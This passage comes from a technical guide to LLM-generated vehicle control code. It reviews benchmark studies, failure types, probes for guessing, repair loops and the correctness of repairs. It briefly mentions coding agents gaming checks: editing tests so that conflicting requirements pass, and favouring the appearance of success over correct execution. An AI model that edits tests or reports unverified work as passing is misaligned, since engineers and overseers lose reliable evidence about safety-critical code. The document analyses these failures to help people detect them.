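Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation*, using 51 vehicle tasks they wrote based on VSS. Without any context, the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high was largely unusable. Giving Gemini a list of the vehicle functions it could call barely helped, and its score on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference program, fell from 0.284 to 0.264. Worked examples alone raised the score to 0.429, and the full prompt raised it to 0.491. CodeBLEU doesn't measure whether the program works, but these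 scores are consistent with the wiper study. Unlike a list of names, an example shows the order of the calls and the types of the values.

### Volvo's catalogue of failures

The wiper task needed hardly any engineering decisions, unlike the tasks in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg, described the interface in the prompt but gave no hints about values such as a safe distance. Six models each wrote 20 Python controllers for each of four functions, 480 programs in total. The researchers ran the programs that compiled in esmini, an open-source traffic simulator, and counted a program as a success only if it passed every test for its function.

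| Function | GPT-4 successes out of 20 | The five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 4 to 17 successes each |
| Change lane to the right if a vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | Only DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral ever passed |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | Mistral 3, CodeGemma 1, the others 0 |
| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | None passed |

In three of the tests, another car cuts in and brakes, leaving 0.4 seconds to react. Two more, for the collision-avoidance function only, add a third car that blocks the way out. The last two contain no threat and check whether the code brakes or swerves unnecessarily. The prompts did not describe the tests, so the models could not write code to fit them.

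The counts are out of date, because the GPT-4 version dates from April 2024 and the open models are of a similar age. The samples are also small, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%. The fall from 20 successes to 1 reflects both the task's unfamiliarity and its difficulty. Nouri and colleagues chose the collision-avoidance task partly because little public code exists for it, but it is also harder, with more vehicles to track and traffic rules to weigh against safety.

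The types of fault will probably stay relevant longer than the counts. Many of the open models' programs failed early because of syntax errors or wrong calls to the interface. GPT-4's failures were harder to see. It wrote 40 programs for the two hardest functions. Seven passed, three did not run, and the other 30 ran but drove badly.

Some of the programs drove badly because of a wrong threshold. Suppose a car at 120 km/h comes up behind one at 60 km/h, closing the gap by 16.7 metres every second, and a lane change takes three seconds. Code that starts the lane change when the time to collision falls below two seconds starts it 33 metres from the other car and hits that car before the lane change is complete. With a threshold of four seconds, the lane change starts at 67 metres and the car gets past. The two programs differ by one digit, and a reader can't tell from the code which digit is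 right.

Most of the models overlooked the case in which both cars travel at the same speed. The closing speed is then zero, so a program that calculates the time to collision divides by zero and stops with an error. Adaptive cruise control produces this case in normal operation because it works to match the speed of the car ahead. A repair that only skips the division when the closing speed is exactly zero can leave a worse fault. When the car ahead pulls away, the closing speed is negative, and so is the time to collision. Any negative number is below the braking threshold, so the car brakes hard.

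CodeGemma often treated the first car in the simulator's list of vehicles as the car in front, without checking its lane or position. That works in a test where the only other car is ahead in the same lane, but on a real road the first car in the list could be in the next lane or behind.

Another fault involved the lane-change command, which moves the car one lane over from its current lane. Some programs split a single lane change into two steps and sent the command in each, so the car crossed two lanes. On the simulated three-lane road, a second move to the right could take the car off the road.

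In six programs, DeepSeek-r1 wrote a test case into the controller itself, which clashed with the simulator. The prompts contained no test cases, so the model presumably made these up. Some models also read the car's position with `ego_car.position[0]`, although the prompt specified `ego_car.s`. This sign of unfamiliarity is worth looking for because it suggests that the models followed a common pattern from their training data instead of the documentation. Two of Mistral's programs for the simplest function put the speed into reverse instead of braking.

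### Missing facts and missing judgement

A project team should sort the faults it finds by whether the model was missing an interface fact or an engineering decision. Adding documentation to the prompt is an easy way to supply missing facts, but it may do nothing for missing decisions, which an engineer has to make.

| Fault | What was missing | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or confused signal | The signal's name, meaning and type | The catalogue, and someone who knows how this car uses it |
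| Two lane changes instead of one | What one command does, and how often the function runs | Interface documentation and the scheduler's timetable |
| First listed car taken for the car ahead | How the simulator orders its list | Interface documentation |
| Division by zero at equal speeds | Nothing, since the formula itself shows the danger | Ordinary review and a test at equal speeds |
| Lane change that starts too late | A threshold that suits this car | Regulations, measurements and a specialist's decision |
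| Wipers that stop on the motorway because the hood switch fails | A decision about which hazard matters more | The hazard analysis |

A model is likely to lack facts about a vehicle's interfaces. Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* that a VSS catalogue can hold thousands of signals, often too many to fit in a prompt. The catalogue also changes between vehicle generations, and many of its terms are absent from training data. Their system, which researchers in Munich built with Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, searches the catalogue for the entries closest in meaning to the engineer's description and passes only those to the model. An optional validator then looks up each chosen signal in the full catalogue. The system produced working code that switches on the hazard lights when a camera detects a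 person, but the catalogue in that trial had only 64 entries.

Some facts, such as Scania's unwritten rules, are never recorded, so a prompt can't include them. *Generation and Verification* reports that generated code matched local coding rules well but organisation-specific structure less well.

The last row of the table comes from the wiper study's requirement. The study's successful programs turn off the wipers whenever the hood signal reads "open". If the hood switch fails and falsely reads "open" at 130 km/h in heavy rain, the same code stops the wipers and the driver can't see the road. This hazard is rated ASIL B in the earlier table of examples. An engineer might make the code ignore the hood signal above walking pace, or require a second sign that the hood is open. Nothing in VSS suggests either safeguard, and a prompt that asks for the wipers to stop "as soon as the hood is open"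 discourages both.

Setting thresholds also requires judgement. Nouri and colleagues note that engineers have to tune these values or derive them from standards, regulations or the company's own expertise. A current model may well suggest a sensible time to collision, since the subject is widely discussed in published work. But the right value for a particular car depends on its brakes, its tyres and the delay of its sensors, and the model does not justify its suggestion in terms of any of these. Once a specialist has chosen the value and written it into the requirements, engineers can give it to the model as a fact in the prompt.

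### What current models still get wrong

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from small microcontroller boards rather than cars, but code for both has to read sensors and drive outputs through interfaces that a compiler can't check. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 598 such tasks, with hidden tests of what the pins, displays and networks did. When the models had only compiler messages to guide them, 99.7% of the programs compiled, and 19.9% of those then failed.

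In one task, the program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the program always reported an ultraviolet level of zero. A correct program would also report zero indoors, so the agent found the mistake only once it could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and see the reading stay at zero.

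Zhao and colleagues examined 309 failures that went away when agents could change the inputs like this. A third came from reversed thresholds or pin polarity, such as an output that switches on when it should switch off. Another 27% came from wrong register addresses, bit masks or scaling formulas. A reversed threshold in a vehicle function would be as dangerous as the unit error in the braking code.

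With full access to the simulated hardware, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks, and all eight models together passed 89.1%. In 43% of the 501 remaining failures, the simulator's output showed the fault but the agent overlooked it. In another 35%, the agent had tested only normal inputs, not the one that failed. The Volvo models' division by zero at equal speeds is a similar failure.

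The benchmark also comes close to measuring unfamiliarity directly. It includes 107 tasks for one chip under two software frameworks, the popular Arduino and the more specialised Zephyr. With compiler messages only, Muse Glimmer 30B passed 68% of the tasks under Arduino and 27% under Zephyr, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 93% and 90%. Part of the gap between frameworks may reflect the extra configuration that Zephyr requires. But the gap was much larger for Muse Glimmer 30B than for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a project should reassess unfamiliarity when it changes models.

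Results for control logic show a similar spread. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) gave agents five tasks, three times each, such as keeping a pressure vessel safe when its door opens or a sensor stops reporting. The agents wrote their own tests and could submit only once. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 14 of the 15 runs, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in eight, and the smallest model in none. The researchers warn that an agent can easily conclude from incomplete tests that its code is correct. For example, it might test that a pump starts at a low level and stops at a high one, but not what happens in between or when the sensor data stops.

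In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026), Petrovic and Knoll, from the Munich group behind the wiper study, had GPT-5 match vehicle events to VSS signals after a search had narrowed the catalogue. It was right every time with 20 candidate signals, as many as in the wiper study, and about 90% of the time with 50. For signals on CAN FD, a faster version of the CAN network whose definitions differ from car to car, it was right 90% and 80% of the time. Confusion between similar names has therefore become rarer, but it increases as the list grows or the names become more specific to one vehicle.

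Moving code to another operating system can expose the same weakness. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on application code for embedded systems, including translation between operating systems. In many failures, the code looked reasonable, but the model had misread a parameter or missed an unstated rule of the target system. Translations from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread passed only 17% of the time on average. When models wrote or completed code, the existing code around the gap helped most reliably, which again favours examples over lists.

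Open models, at least, still produce code that does not compile. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports on 2,960 generated test programs for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Of these, 2,259 did not compile at first, mostly because they omitted required header files or pointed to the wrong paths. Such errors at least let the engineer see that the model was guessing. By contrast, when Amilon and colleagues had models write two modules to Scania's specifications, every reported version compiled, but the generated versions of one module did not get through functional verification, although the handwritten version did.

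These benchmarks show much less about engineering judgement, because the tasks usually include the numbers. For example, García-Carrasco's pump must start below a level of 30, stop above 80 and switch off after 1,000 milliseconds without valid data. None of the 2026 studies above repeats Volvo's test of leaving the thresholds out. The high pass rates therefore support using a current model to implement decisions that specialists have made and written down, but only weakly support letting it make those decisions.

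### Four probes for guessing

An engineer can run four quick probes on a first draft before serious verification. One clear failure is enough reason to treat the task as unfamiliar to the model. Passing all four is weaker evidence that the model knows the task, because each probe can miss some unfamiliar tasks.

The easiest method is to check every signal against the catalogue with an ordinary program, not another model. *Req2Road* (2026), a paper on a system for generating vehicle tests, recommends this check for VSS names, along with human approval of any test that matters for a release. The program should look up the signal's name, data type, unit and permitted values, and whether the code may write to it. Checking only the name would miss the problem in a usage example on Eclipse Leda's page, which sets the wiper mode to the meaningless word "Foo" and receives the reply "OK" because the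 signal accepts any text. Invented names are also worth recording. *Learning from Execution* (2026), a study of code generation for private software libraries, describes a system that stores warnings about them for later prompts.

A catalogue check would have caught the invented signals in the wiper study. It would have missed the confusion between `Wiping.Mode` and `Wiping.System.Mode`, because both exist and a program may set either. It also can't show whether a particular car provides a signal that the standard catalogue lists. Someone still has to compare the signal names with the vehicle's own configuration and read each signal's description next to the line of code that uses it.

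Constants need a different check. The engineer asks for a table of every number in the code, with its unit and source, and then opens the sources. A source can be a requirement, a clause in a regulation, a datasheet or a measurement, but not "typical value". Petrovic and Knoll describe a system that applies this check when it generates tests for emergency braking. It first gathers the relevant clauses and tables of UN Regulation No. 152, and every value in a test has to come from one of them. The table should include numbers that do not look like settings. In the code that treated the first listed car as the car ahead, the suspicious constant is the 0 that selects the first entry.

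This probe can't find a number that is missing from the code. If a function has no timeout for lost sensor data, there is no timeout value to check. A model may also apply a real clause to the wrong situation or cite one that does not exist, so the table can't be relied on until a person has checked it. Even a genuine source may give only a legal minimum, which can be a poor choice for a particular car.

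Comparing several independent drafts can reveal what the prompt leaves unspecified. The engineer starts a fresh session for each draft, preferably using more than one model, and runs all the drafts on the same inputs. Pavel and colleagues describe ClarifyGPT, a method that automates this. If the drafts give different outputs for the same input, it flags the requirement as ambiguous and prompts the user to clarify it. For a braking function, five drafts with thresholds ranging from one to four seconds would show that the requirement is missing a number, even if each draft looks convincing alone.

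Agreement between drafts proves little. All three online models in the wiper study invented signals from the same short prompt, and most of the models in the Volvo study omitted the case of equal speeds. Rare faults can also go unnoticed. If one draft in five contains a fault, a set of five will be free of it about a third of the time. Differences between drafts appear only on inputs that trigger them, so drafts that handle equal speeds differently will look identical until someone tests that case.

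The last probe is to remove the interface description from the prompt. Nouri and colleagues did this with some prompts to find out whether their models had been trained on code for the simulator. A request for the missing description is a good response. If the model invents a description without comment, the engineer should expect it to fill smaller gaps in the real prompt without comment too. If it reproduces the correct names, the interface was probably in its training data, unless an agent found them in the project's files. Deleting a threshold from the requirement works the same way.

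Changing names and conventions in the prompt tests whether the model follows the documentation when it conflicts with patterns learned in training. In a throwaway copy of the Volvo prompt, an engineer could change `ego_car.s` to an arbitrary name and let 1 mean right instead of left. Code that still uses 1 for left would send the car the wrong way and would show that the model relied on its training. The engineer should run such code only in a simulator with the same changes, and an agent must not have access to the original files. A model that passes follows the documentation closely, so if the documentation gives the wrong sign, its code will contain the same error.

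## Why a repair loop may not produce a correct program

These probes help an engineer decide what to add to the prompt before a repair loop starts. The loop must then turn an imperfect draft into a program that meets its requirements. It can fail even with a capable model, often because of what one step passes to the next.

### The loop as an algorithm

1. Draft: the model receives the requirement and its context and writes a first program.
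2. Check: tools compile the program and run the tests. If everything passes, the loop ends and returns the program.
3. Report: a script turns the failures into text.
4. Revise: the model receives the requirement, the last program and the report, and writes a new program.
5. Stop or repeat: if the loop has used up its rounds, time or money, it ends without a passing program. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

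In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) writes the revision step as a function of the problem, the previous program and the previous error. A loop in this simple form does not use any older versions. Coding agents usually keep their earlier attempts in the conversation, at least until it grows too long.

The algorithm stops when the program passes or the budget runs out. It has no stopping condition for a task that is impossible as stated, so an engineer has to add one.

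### How the loop goes wrong

A report often describes a symptom but not its cause. A simulator can record that the car hit another vehicle after 13.3 seconds, but many faults could lead to that collision. For example, the emergency brake code converts a speed to metres per second when it is already in that unit. The calculated time to collision is therefore 3.6 times too long, so with a threshold of one second the car brakes only 0.28 seconds before impact. The model could remove the conversion or raise the threshold to 3.6 seconds, and the car would pass the collision test either way. But raising the threshold leaves the wrong speed in the code, and if an engineer later removes the conversion, the car will brake hard 3.6 seconds before any possible collision.

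Sometimes the model needs a fact that neither the prompt nor the error report contains. An error message can rule out one guess without supplying the right answer. In the wiper study, Pavel and colleagues got correct programs only when the prompt contained both the signal list and a code skeleton.

A fix can also break another part of the program. A model might add a timeout that cancels braking when radar data stops arriving. The program then passes the test for a dead radar, but if the timeout is too short, a single late message releases the brakes during an emergency stop. The loop therefore has to rerun every test in every round, not just the one that failed.

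A model can also go back and forth between faulty versions of a program. Suppose the braking threshold is low and the car hits the vehicle ahead. The model raises the threshold, but then the car brakes for a vehicle in the next lane, so the model lowers it again. The actual fault is that the code never checks which lane the other vehicle is in. If developers have turned off random sampling and the loop keeps no older versions, a model that returns to an earlier program will repeat the same changes until the budget runs out.

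Some requirements conflict. The five-cycle rule delays full braking by 50 milliseconds, but another requirement might set a limit of 30 milliseconds from the first detection. No program can meet both, so the loop can produce a passing program only if the tests miss the conflict or an agent edits the tests.

Finally, the budget may run out while the program is still improving. Some loops then return the version that passed the most tests. An engineer should treat that version as a failed program, because a program that passes six of seven tests can still cause a collision in the seventh.

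A loop can also stop too early, when a wrong program passes the checks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 confirmed failures of coding agents from GitHub issue trackers and lists among the causes a tendency to put the appearance of success ahead of correct execution.

### What more tries can achieve

Researchers often measure code generation by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently generated programs is correct. If each program is correct with probability p, all k are incorrect with probability (1−p)^k, so pass@k is 1−(1−p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, pass@k is about 64%.

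Suppose that for 30% of a project's tasks the prompt lacks a necessary fact. For those tasks p is zero, so no number of tries can raise overall success above 70%. The table assumes p = 0.05 for the other tasks. Its last column gives the probability that a fact is missing, given that every try so far has failed.

| Tries | Success if p = 0.05 for every task | Success if 30% of tasks lack a fact | Chance that a fact is missing after only failures |
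|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% | 31% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 36% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% | 54% |
| 60 | 95% | 67% | 90% |

A few failures by a weak model are little evidence that the prompt is missing a fact, but the same failures by a stronger model are much better evidence. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt when the prompt is complete, five failures in a row raise the probability of a missing fact from 30% to 93%. An engineer using a stronger model should therefore stop retrying sooner and check the prompt.

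Real tries are not independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case 20 tries are no better than one. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks at the first attempt. Eight more tries raised the total to 74.9%. If the tries had been independent, with a 56.6% chance of success on every task, the total would have exceeded 99.9%, so many of the remaining tasks were close to impossible for this model.

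Attempts in a repair loop also depend on each other because the model is given its last program. Verma compared retries in which the model received the original prompt alone, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to explain the fault first. When the model received its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model received the original prompt alone.

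This anchoring made repair worse than starting again for the smallest model, which solved 68.8% of tasks in each of the three conditions that showed it the failed program. Adding test output to a bare notice that the program had failed made no measurable difference. At seven billion parameters the disadvantage of repair had nearly disappeared, and across six model configurations it shrank as first attempts improved. A better model's failed draft is usually closer to a correct program, so staying near it does less harm.

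Verma tested models far smaller than the ones a carmaker would probably use, so the size of the penalty won't carry over, but the control group is still useful. Compared with no retry, test feedback appeared to raise the smallest model's success rate by 12.2 percentage points, but asking again without feedback raised it by more. Anyone who claims that a repair loop works should compare it with the same number of fresh drafts.

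### What undecidability rules out

Engineers sometimes argue that no repair loop can be reliable because program correctness is undecidable. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

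No checker can decide for every program whether it ever requests braking on an empty road. If one could, it could also decide whether any given program P finishes. Someone could write a new program that first runs P without letting it touch the brakes and then requests braking on an empty road. The new program would request braking exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

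The theorem rules out a universal checker for step 2 of the loop, but not a checker for a particular program or a restricted class of programs. Scania's ECU code has no recursion and no unbounded loops, so every call finishes and Turing's problem does not arise. The five-cycle rule needs only a counter from 0 to 5 and one yes-or-no input each from the radar and the camera. A tester can run all 6 × 4 = 24 cases.

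Larger functions have far too many cases to run one by one. A timer with a 16-bit value, a 16-bit minimum, a 16-bit maximum and a direction has about 560 trillion cases, which would take about 18 years to test at a million cases a second. A proof tool can cover all the cases at once by reasoning about the formulas. In practice, such tools may fail on code that mixes floating-point arithmetic, long histories and messages from other ECUs, but mostly because of the code's size.

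For small control functions, missing facts and weak specifications are a more serious obstacle than undecidability. A tester who runs all 24 cases can confirm that the code waits for five detections, but cannot tell from them whether the camera signal uses 1 for "obstacle" or for "clear".

### Volvo's simulation loop

Volvo's researchers also built a repair loop around the esmini simulator. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write the function that changes lane to avoid an imminent collision. The tests held the car's speed constant, so the code could not avoid the collision by braking.

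The simulator logged the position and speed of every vehicle at each time step. The model could not reliably interpret these logs, so a script turned them into sentences, such as "Ego was involved in a collision at time: 13.3 seconds". The correction prompt combined these sentences with a description of each scenario, the task and the latest version of the code.

Each start produced one draft and one correction, without feedback from earlier starts. The pipeline kept whichever version had passed the most of the seven tests. Twenty starts produced 40 versions in less than an hour.

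| Result of the correction | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ran in every test and passed more tests than the draft | 5 |
| Ran in every test but did not improve on the draft | 9 |
| Hit runtime errors in some tests | 3 |
| Could not run in the simulator | 3 |

The researchers count the last six as regressions, which the pipeline detected and discarded. The number of passed tests rose by an average of 9.2% over the 14 corrections that ran fully, and by 37% over the five that improved. If both figures are plain averages, the other nine passed about 6% fewer tests on average, so some corrections that ran without errors also made the driving worse.

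Version 3, a first draft, passed six of the seven tests, but its correction did not pass them all. The first version to pass all seven was version 26, the correction of a draft that had passed only four. The number of tests a draft passed was therefore a poor guide to how close it was to success. GPT-4 had two full passes in 40 versions, a rate of 5%. At that rate the first success takes 20 versions on average, so a wait of 26 is about what chance would produce.

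Nouri and colleagues argue that correcting a failed program is better than discarding it, but their figures for adaptive cruise control support this only weakly. Six of 20 first drafts passed every test, and the loop then repaired five of the 14 that failed. Fourteen new drafts at the same 30% rate would have produced about four successes, and a difference of one program could easily be luck. For the five open models, correction produced no additional successes, possibly because the longer correction prompts exceeded what those models could handle.

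The first drafts behind these results are probably the same ones described in Nouri and colleagues' catalogue of failures, so the results do not add independent evidence about first drafts. Both papers use the same six models and report the same counts of six and one for GPT-4, as well as the same three successes for Mistral and one for CodeGemma on adaptive cruise control.

The researchers also showed a recorded demonstration to 11 experts at two carmakers, though the paper once gives the number as 12. Seven rated the tool "very useful" and the others "useful". Eight mentioned a lower workload for developers. The experts averaged 12 years' experience, but they judged the tool from the recording and had not used it on their own work.

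The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. One expert warned that the model lacks the wider context of how the car will use the function, so a person must supervise it. Another stressed that the feedback depends on suitable traffic scenarios. The experts also proposed updating the function description whenever a round of simulation exposes a gap in it. The loop could then repair a bad requirement as well as bad code, provided that a person approves the change.

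That fits the tool's stated purpose. Volvo's researchers designed it for the concept phase, when engineers are still looking for contradictions and ambiguities in a function's description. They wrote the controllers in Python and did not use them in production.

### What later work changed

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes made it worse. A repair loop provides external feedback, so the finding applies mainly to a model that reviews its code without running it.

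In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used Python exercises to test repair loops with feedback. They compared each loop with a set of fresh drafts equal in number to the loop's drafts and repairs combined. The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent, and they depended on how the loop divided its attempts between drafts and repairs. Ten GPT-4 drafts with one repair each did 5% better than 20 fresh drafts, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 fresh drafts. Volvo's loop, with one correction per draft, follows the better pattern.

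When Olausson and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's explanations of the faults in its code with explanations by human programmers, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could often write the fix once a programmer had identified the cause, which suggests that diagnosis was a large part of its difficulty.

Later models are better at both steps. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' mathematical reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them within the same answer. Arimbur ran seven newer models on two sets of short Python problems, with up to four repairs each. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set and 16 to 30 on the other, including a Llama model with only eight billion parameters. Arimbur also reports that repair's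 advantage over fresh drafts grows with the model's ability, which is consistent with Verma's shrinking penalty.

The models in Arimbur's study repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong result. In a vehicle function, wrong results are also more dangerous than name errors. The study used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so it can't show how many repairs passed the tests without making the program correct.

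### Four kinds of feedback on embedded tasks

The embedded-software benchmark by García-Carrasco and colleagues comes closer to vehicle control. It tested seven models on five control tasks under four kinds of feedback, repeating each combination three times, for 420 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent submitted once and had no tools to verify its code. In the second, it also submitted once, but could first build, run and test the code any number of times, using tests it wrote itself. The other two conditions allowed repeated submissions within an hour. After each submission, the agent received only a pass or fail in one condition, and a detailed account of what had failed in the other.

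| Model (15 runs per condition) | No feedback | Own tests | Pass or fail | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven (105 runs) | 37 (35%) | 39 (37%) | 48 (46%) | 56 (53%) |

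The agents' own tests made almost no difference, with 39 passes against 37. One likely reason is that the tests shared the agents' misreadings of the requirements. Feedback from an independent evaluator helped more, especially when it included details instead of only the result. But some of that gain comes from the extra submissions, each of which is another chance to pass the evaluator's tests.

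The researchers calculate that, with only 15 runs per cell, a model's pass rate would have to change by roughly 45 percentage points for the benchmark to detect it reliably. GPT-5.4's scores of 13 to 15 therefore can't show whether feedback helped it. The larger rise for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, from 4 to 10, suggests that this model can often repair a fault that someone else has found.

The tasks also show why simple tests miss faults. In one, a heater must switch on below 47 degrees and off above 52, and the temperature must never exceed 56. The chamber keeps warming after the heater stops, so code that follows the thresholds exactly can still overshoot. A report that the temperature passed 56 degrees describes the symptom but not the cause. The repair is to switch the heater off early while the temperature is rising.

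The hardest task was programming a filter tank to restart its sequence if the water turns cloudy again while settling or draining. When the agents relied on their own tests, only GPT-5.4 solved it, in two of three runs. The smallest model averaged 55 million tokens and 716 tool calls per run but submitted a program in only eight of its 60 runs.

The benchmark used a simulated microcontroller and text messages in place of electrical signals. It did not include sensor jitter, communication delays or the other disturbances that real hardware adds.

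### Repairing a file or a whole project

How much code a repair is allowed to change also affects the result. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) proposes a loop that finds a security hole, repairs it, and then runs one set of tests that attempts the attack and another that checks that the software still works. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) reports results for a web application that ChatGPT generated in three programming languages. ChatGPT-5 had up to four rounds for each repair.

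| Scope of the repair | Cases | Secure and working after round 1 | After rounds 2 to 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One requirement | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| One vulnerability, with its related files | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

The PHP version was the only project that never succeeded. From the second round on, the attacks failed, but so did every functional test. A loop that ran only the attack tests would have accepted this code. A repair loop for vehicle code has the same weakness if it tests only for collisions, because a car that never moves will pass.

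This failure occurred even though every report on the three projects listed the points of attack, the evidence in the code and the places to change. Cheng notes that a detailed report can still describe the wrong cause, and that a model working on a large scope is then more likely to patch symptoms.

Cheng concludes that narrower repairs are more trustworthy. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the file-level prompts also named the vulnerability and included the test that exploited it. For the larger scopes, the model had to find the vulnerability itself. The better results may therefore come as much from the extra information as from the smaller scope. Cheng also cautions against assuming that findings from web applications apply to embedded software.

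### When to stop the loop

Most successful repairs come early. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. But two of Cheng's single-requirement repairs succeeded only in the fourth and last round, so a strict limit of two rounds will lose some good programs. A sensible default is two repairs per draft, followed by a fresh draft in a new session. The engineer can allow more rounds if each one fixes something without breaking anything else.

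If about five fresh drafts from a capable model all fail, the engineer should suspect a problem with the task rather than the model. They can often tell from the log what to do next.

| What the log shows | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Each version fails on a new invented name | An interface fact is missing | Stop and add the documentation |
| The same test fails although the code keeps changing | The report describes only a symptom | Add intermediate values, such as the computed speed, to the report |
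| A test that passed before now fails | The repair has a side effect | Go back one version and limit what the model may change |
| An earlier version returns | The model is circling | Start afresh and report all the failures together |
| Two tests never pass in the same version | The requirements may conflict | Ask the person responsible for the requirements to decide |
| Each round fixes more when the budget ends | The budget was too small | Allow a few more rounds |

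To use this table, the engineer needs a record of every version and its test results. A loop that stores only the best version discards most of that evidence.

### If failure becomes rare

These failures may well become unusual soon. GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 embedded runs with no feedback and all 15 when told whether each submission had passed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.2% on EmbedGym with full access to the simulated hardware. Seeing a failed program hurts performance less as models improve, and agents can search a project's files for facts that an engineer forgot to put in the prompt. If a model succeeds nine times out of ten, at least one of two independent tries will succeed 99% of the time. Repair loops may already fail only rarely on small functions with complete documentation and clear requirements.

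Even so, 15 passes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of 18%. A success rate of 98.2% would leave nine faulty functions in a project with 500.

The benchmark's design matters more than its sample size. García-Carrasco and colleagues made sure that every hidden check followed from a requirement in the written task. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but it means the benchmark doesn't test how they handle missing facts or unstated requirements. High scores therefore can't show how often a carmaker's specification is complete, and using a better model won't recover facts that nobody recorded.

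Extra tries can even do harm when a necessary fact is missing. Suppose that every program the model writes is wrong as a result, but each has a 1% chance of passing the tests anyway. Over 20 independent tries, there is an 18% chance that at least one wrong program passes and the loop returns it as a success.

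## Judging whether a repaired program is correct

A repair loop that succeeds has produced a plausible repair, meaning one that passes the tests. An incorrect repair can pass the same tests, so an engineer needs other evidence to judge whether the repair is correct.

### Three repairs of one braking fault

An emergency-braking function requests full braking when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 1.5 seconds. The draft is in Python, like Volvo's controllers. When both vehicles are moving at the same speed, the program divides by zero and stops running, a fault that most of Volvo's models also produced. A model generates three repairs.

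- Repair A sets the time to collision to 0 when the closing speed is zero.
- Repair B adds 0.001 to the closing speed before dividing.
- Repair C divides only when the closing speed is positive, and otherwise assumes that no collision is approaching. It also adds a separate minimum-gap check, which requests gentle braking when the gap is below 5 metres at more than 30 km/h.

The car drives at 100 km/h in all six tests below.

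| Test | Gap | Closing speed | Required braking | Unrepaired | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing fast, near | 20 m | 20 m/s | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Closing fast, far | 60 m | 20 m/s | None | None | None | None | None |
| Steady following | 40 m | 0 m/s | None | Stops with an error | Full | None | None |
| Car ahead pulls away | 40 m | −2 m/s | None | Full | Full | Full | None |
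| Exactly at the limit | 30 m | 20 m/s | None | None | None | Full | None |
| Following too closely | 4 m | 0 m/s | Gentle | Stops with an error | Full | None | Gentle |

Repair A prevents the error, but 0 is below 1.5, so the car brakes hard while following another car at a steady speed. This happens when the closing speed is exactly zero, which is common in steady traffic if the radar reports speed in steps of 0.25 m/s. A simulator that calculates with many decimal places may almost never produce that value, so Repair A could pass hours of simulation and fail on its first drive.

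Repair B gives 40,000 seconds for steady following, which is harmless. But when the car ahead pulls away at 2 m/s, the divisor is −1.999 and the result is about −20 seconds, which is also below 1.5. Adaptive cruise control keeps its distance by making small corrections, so the closing speed may be negative about half the time, and the car would soon brake for no reason. Repair B also still divides by zero, now at a closing speed of −0.001 m/s.

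The unrepaired function also brakes for a car that is pulling away, but the bug report covered only the error at equal speeds. A test based on that report can't distinguish Repair B from Repair C.

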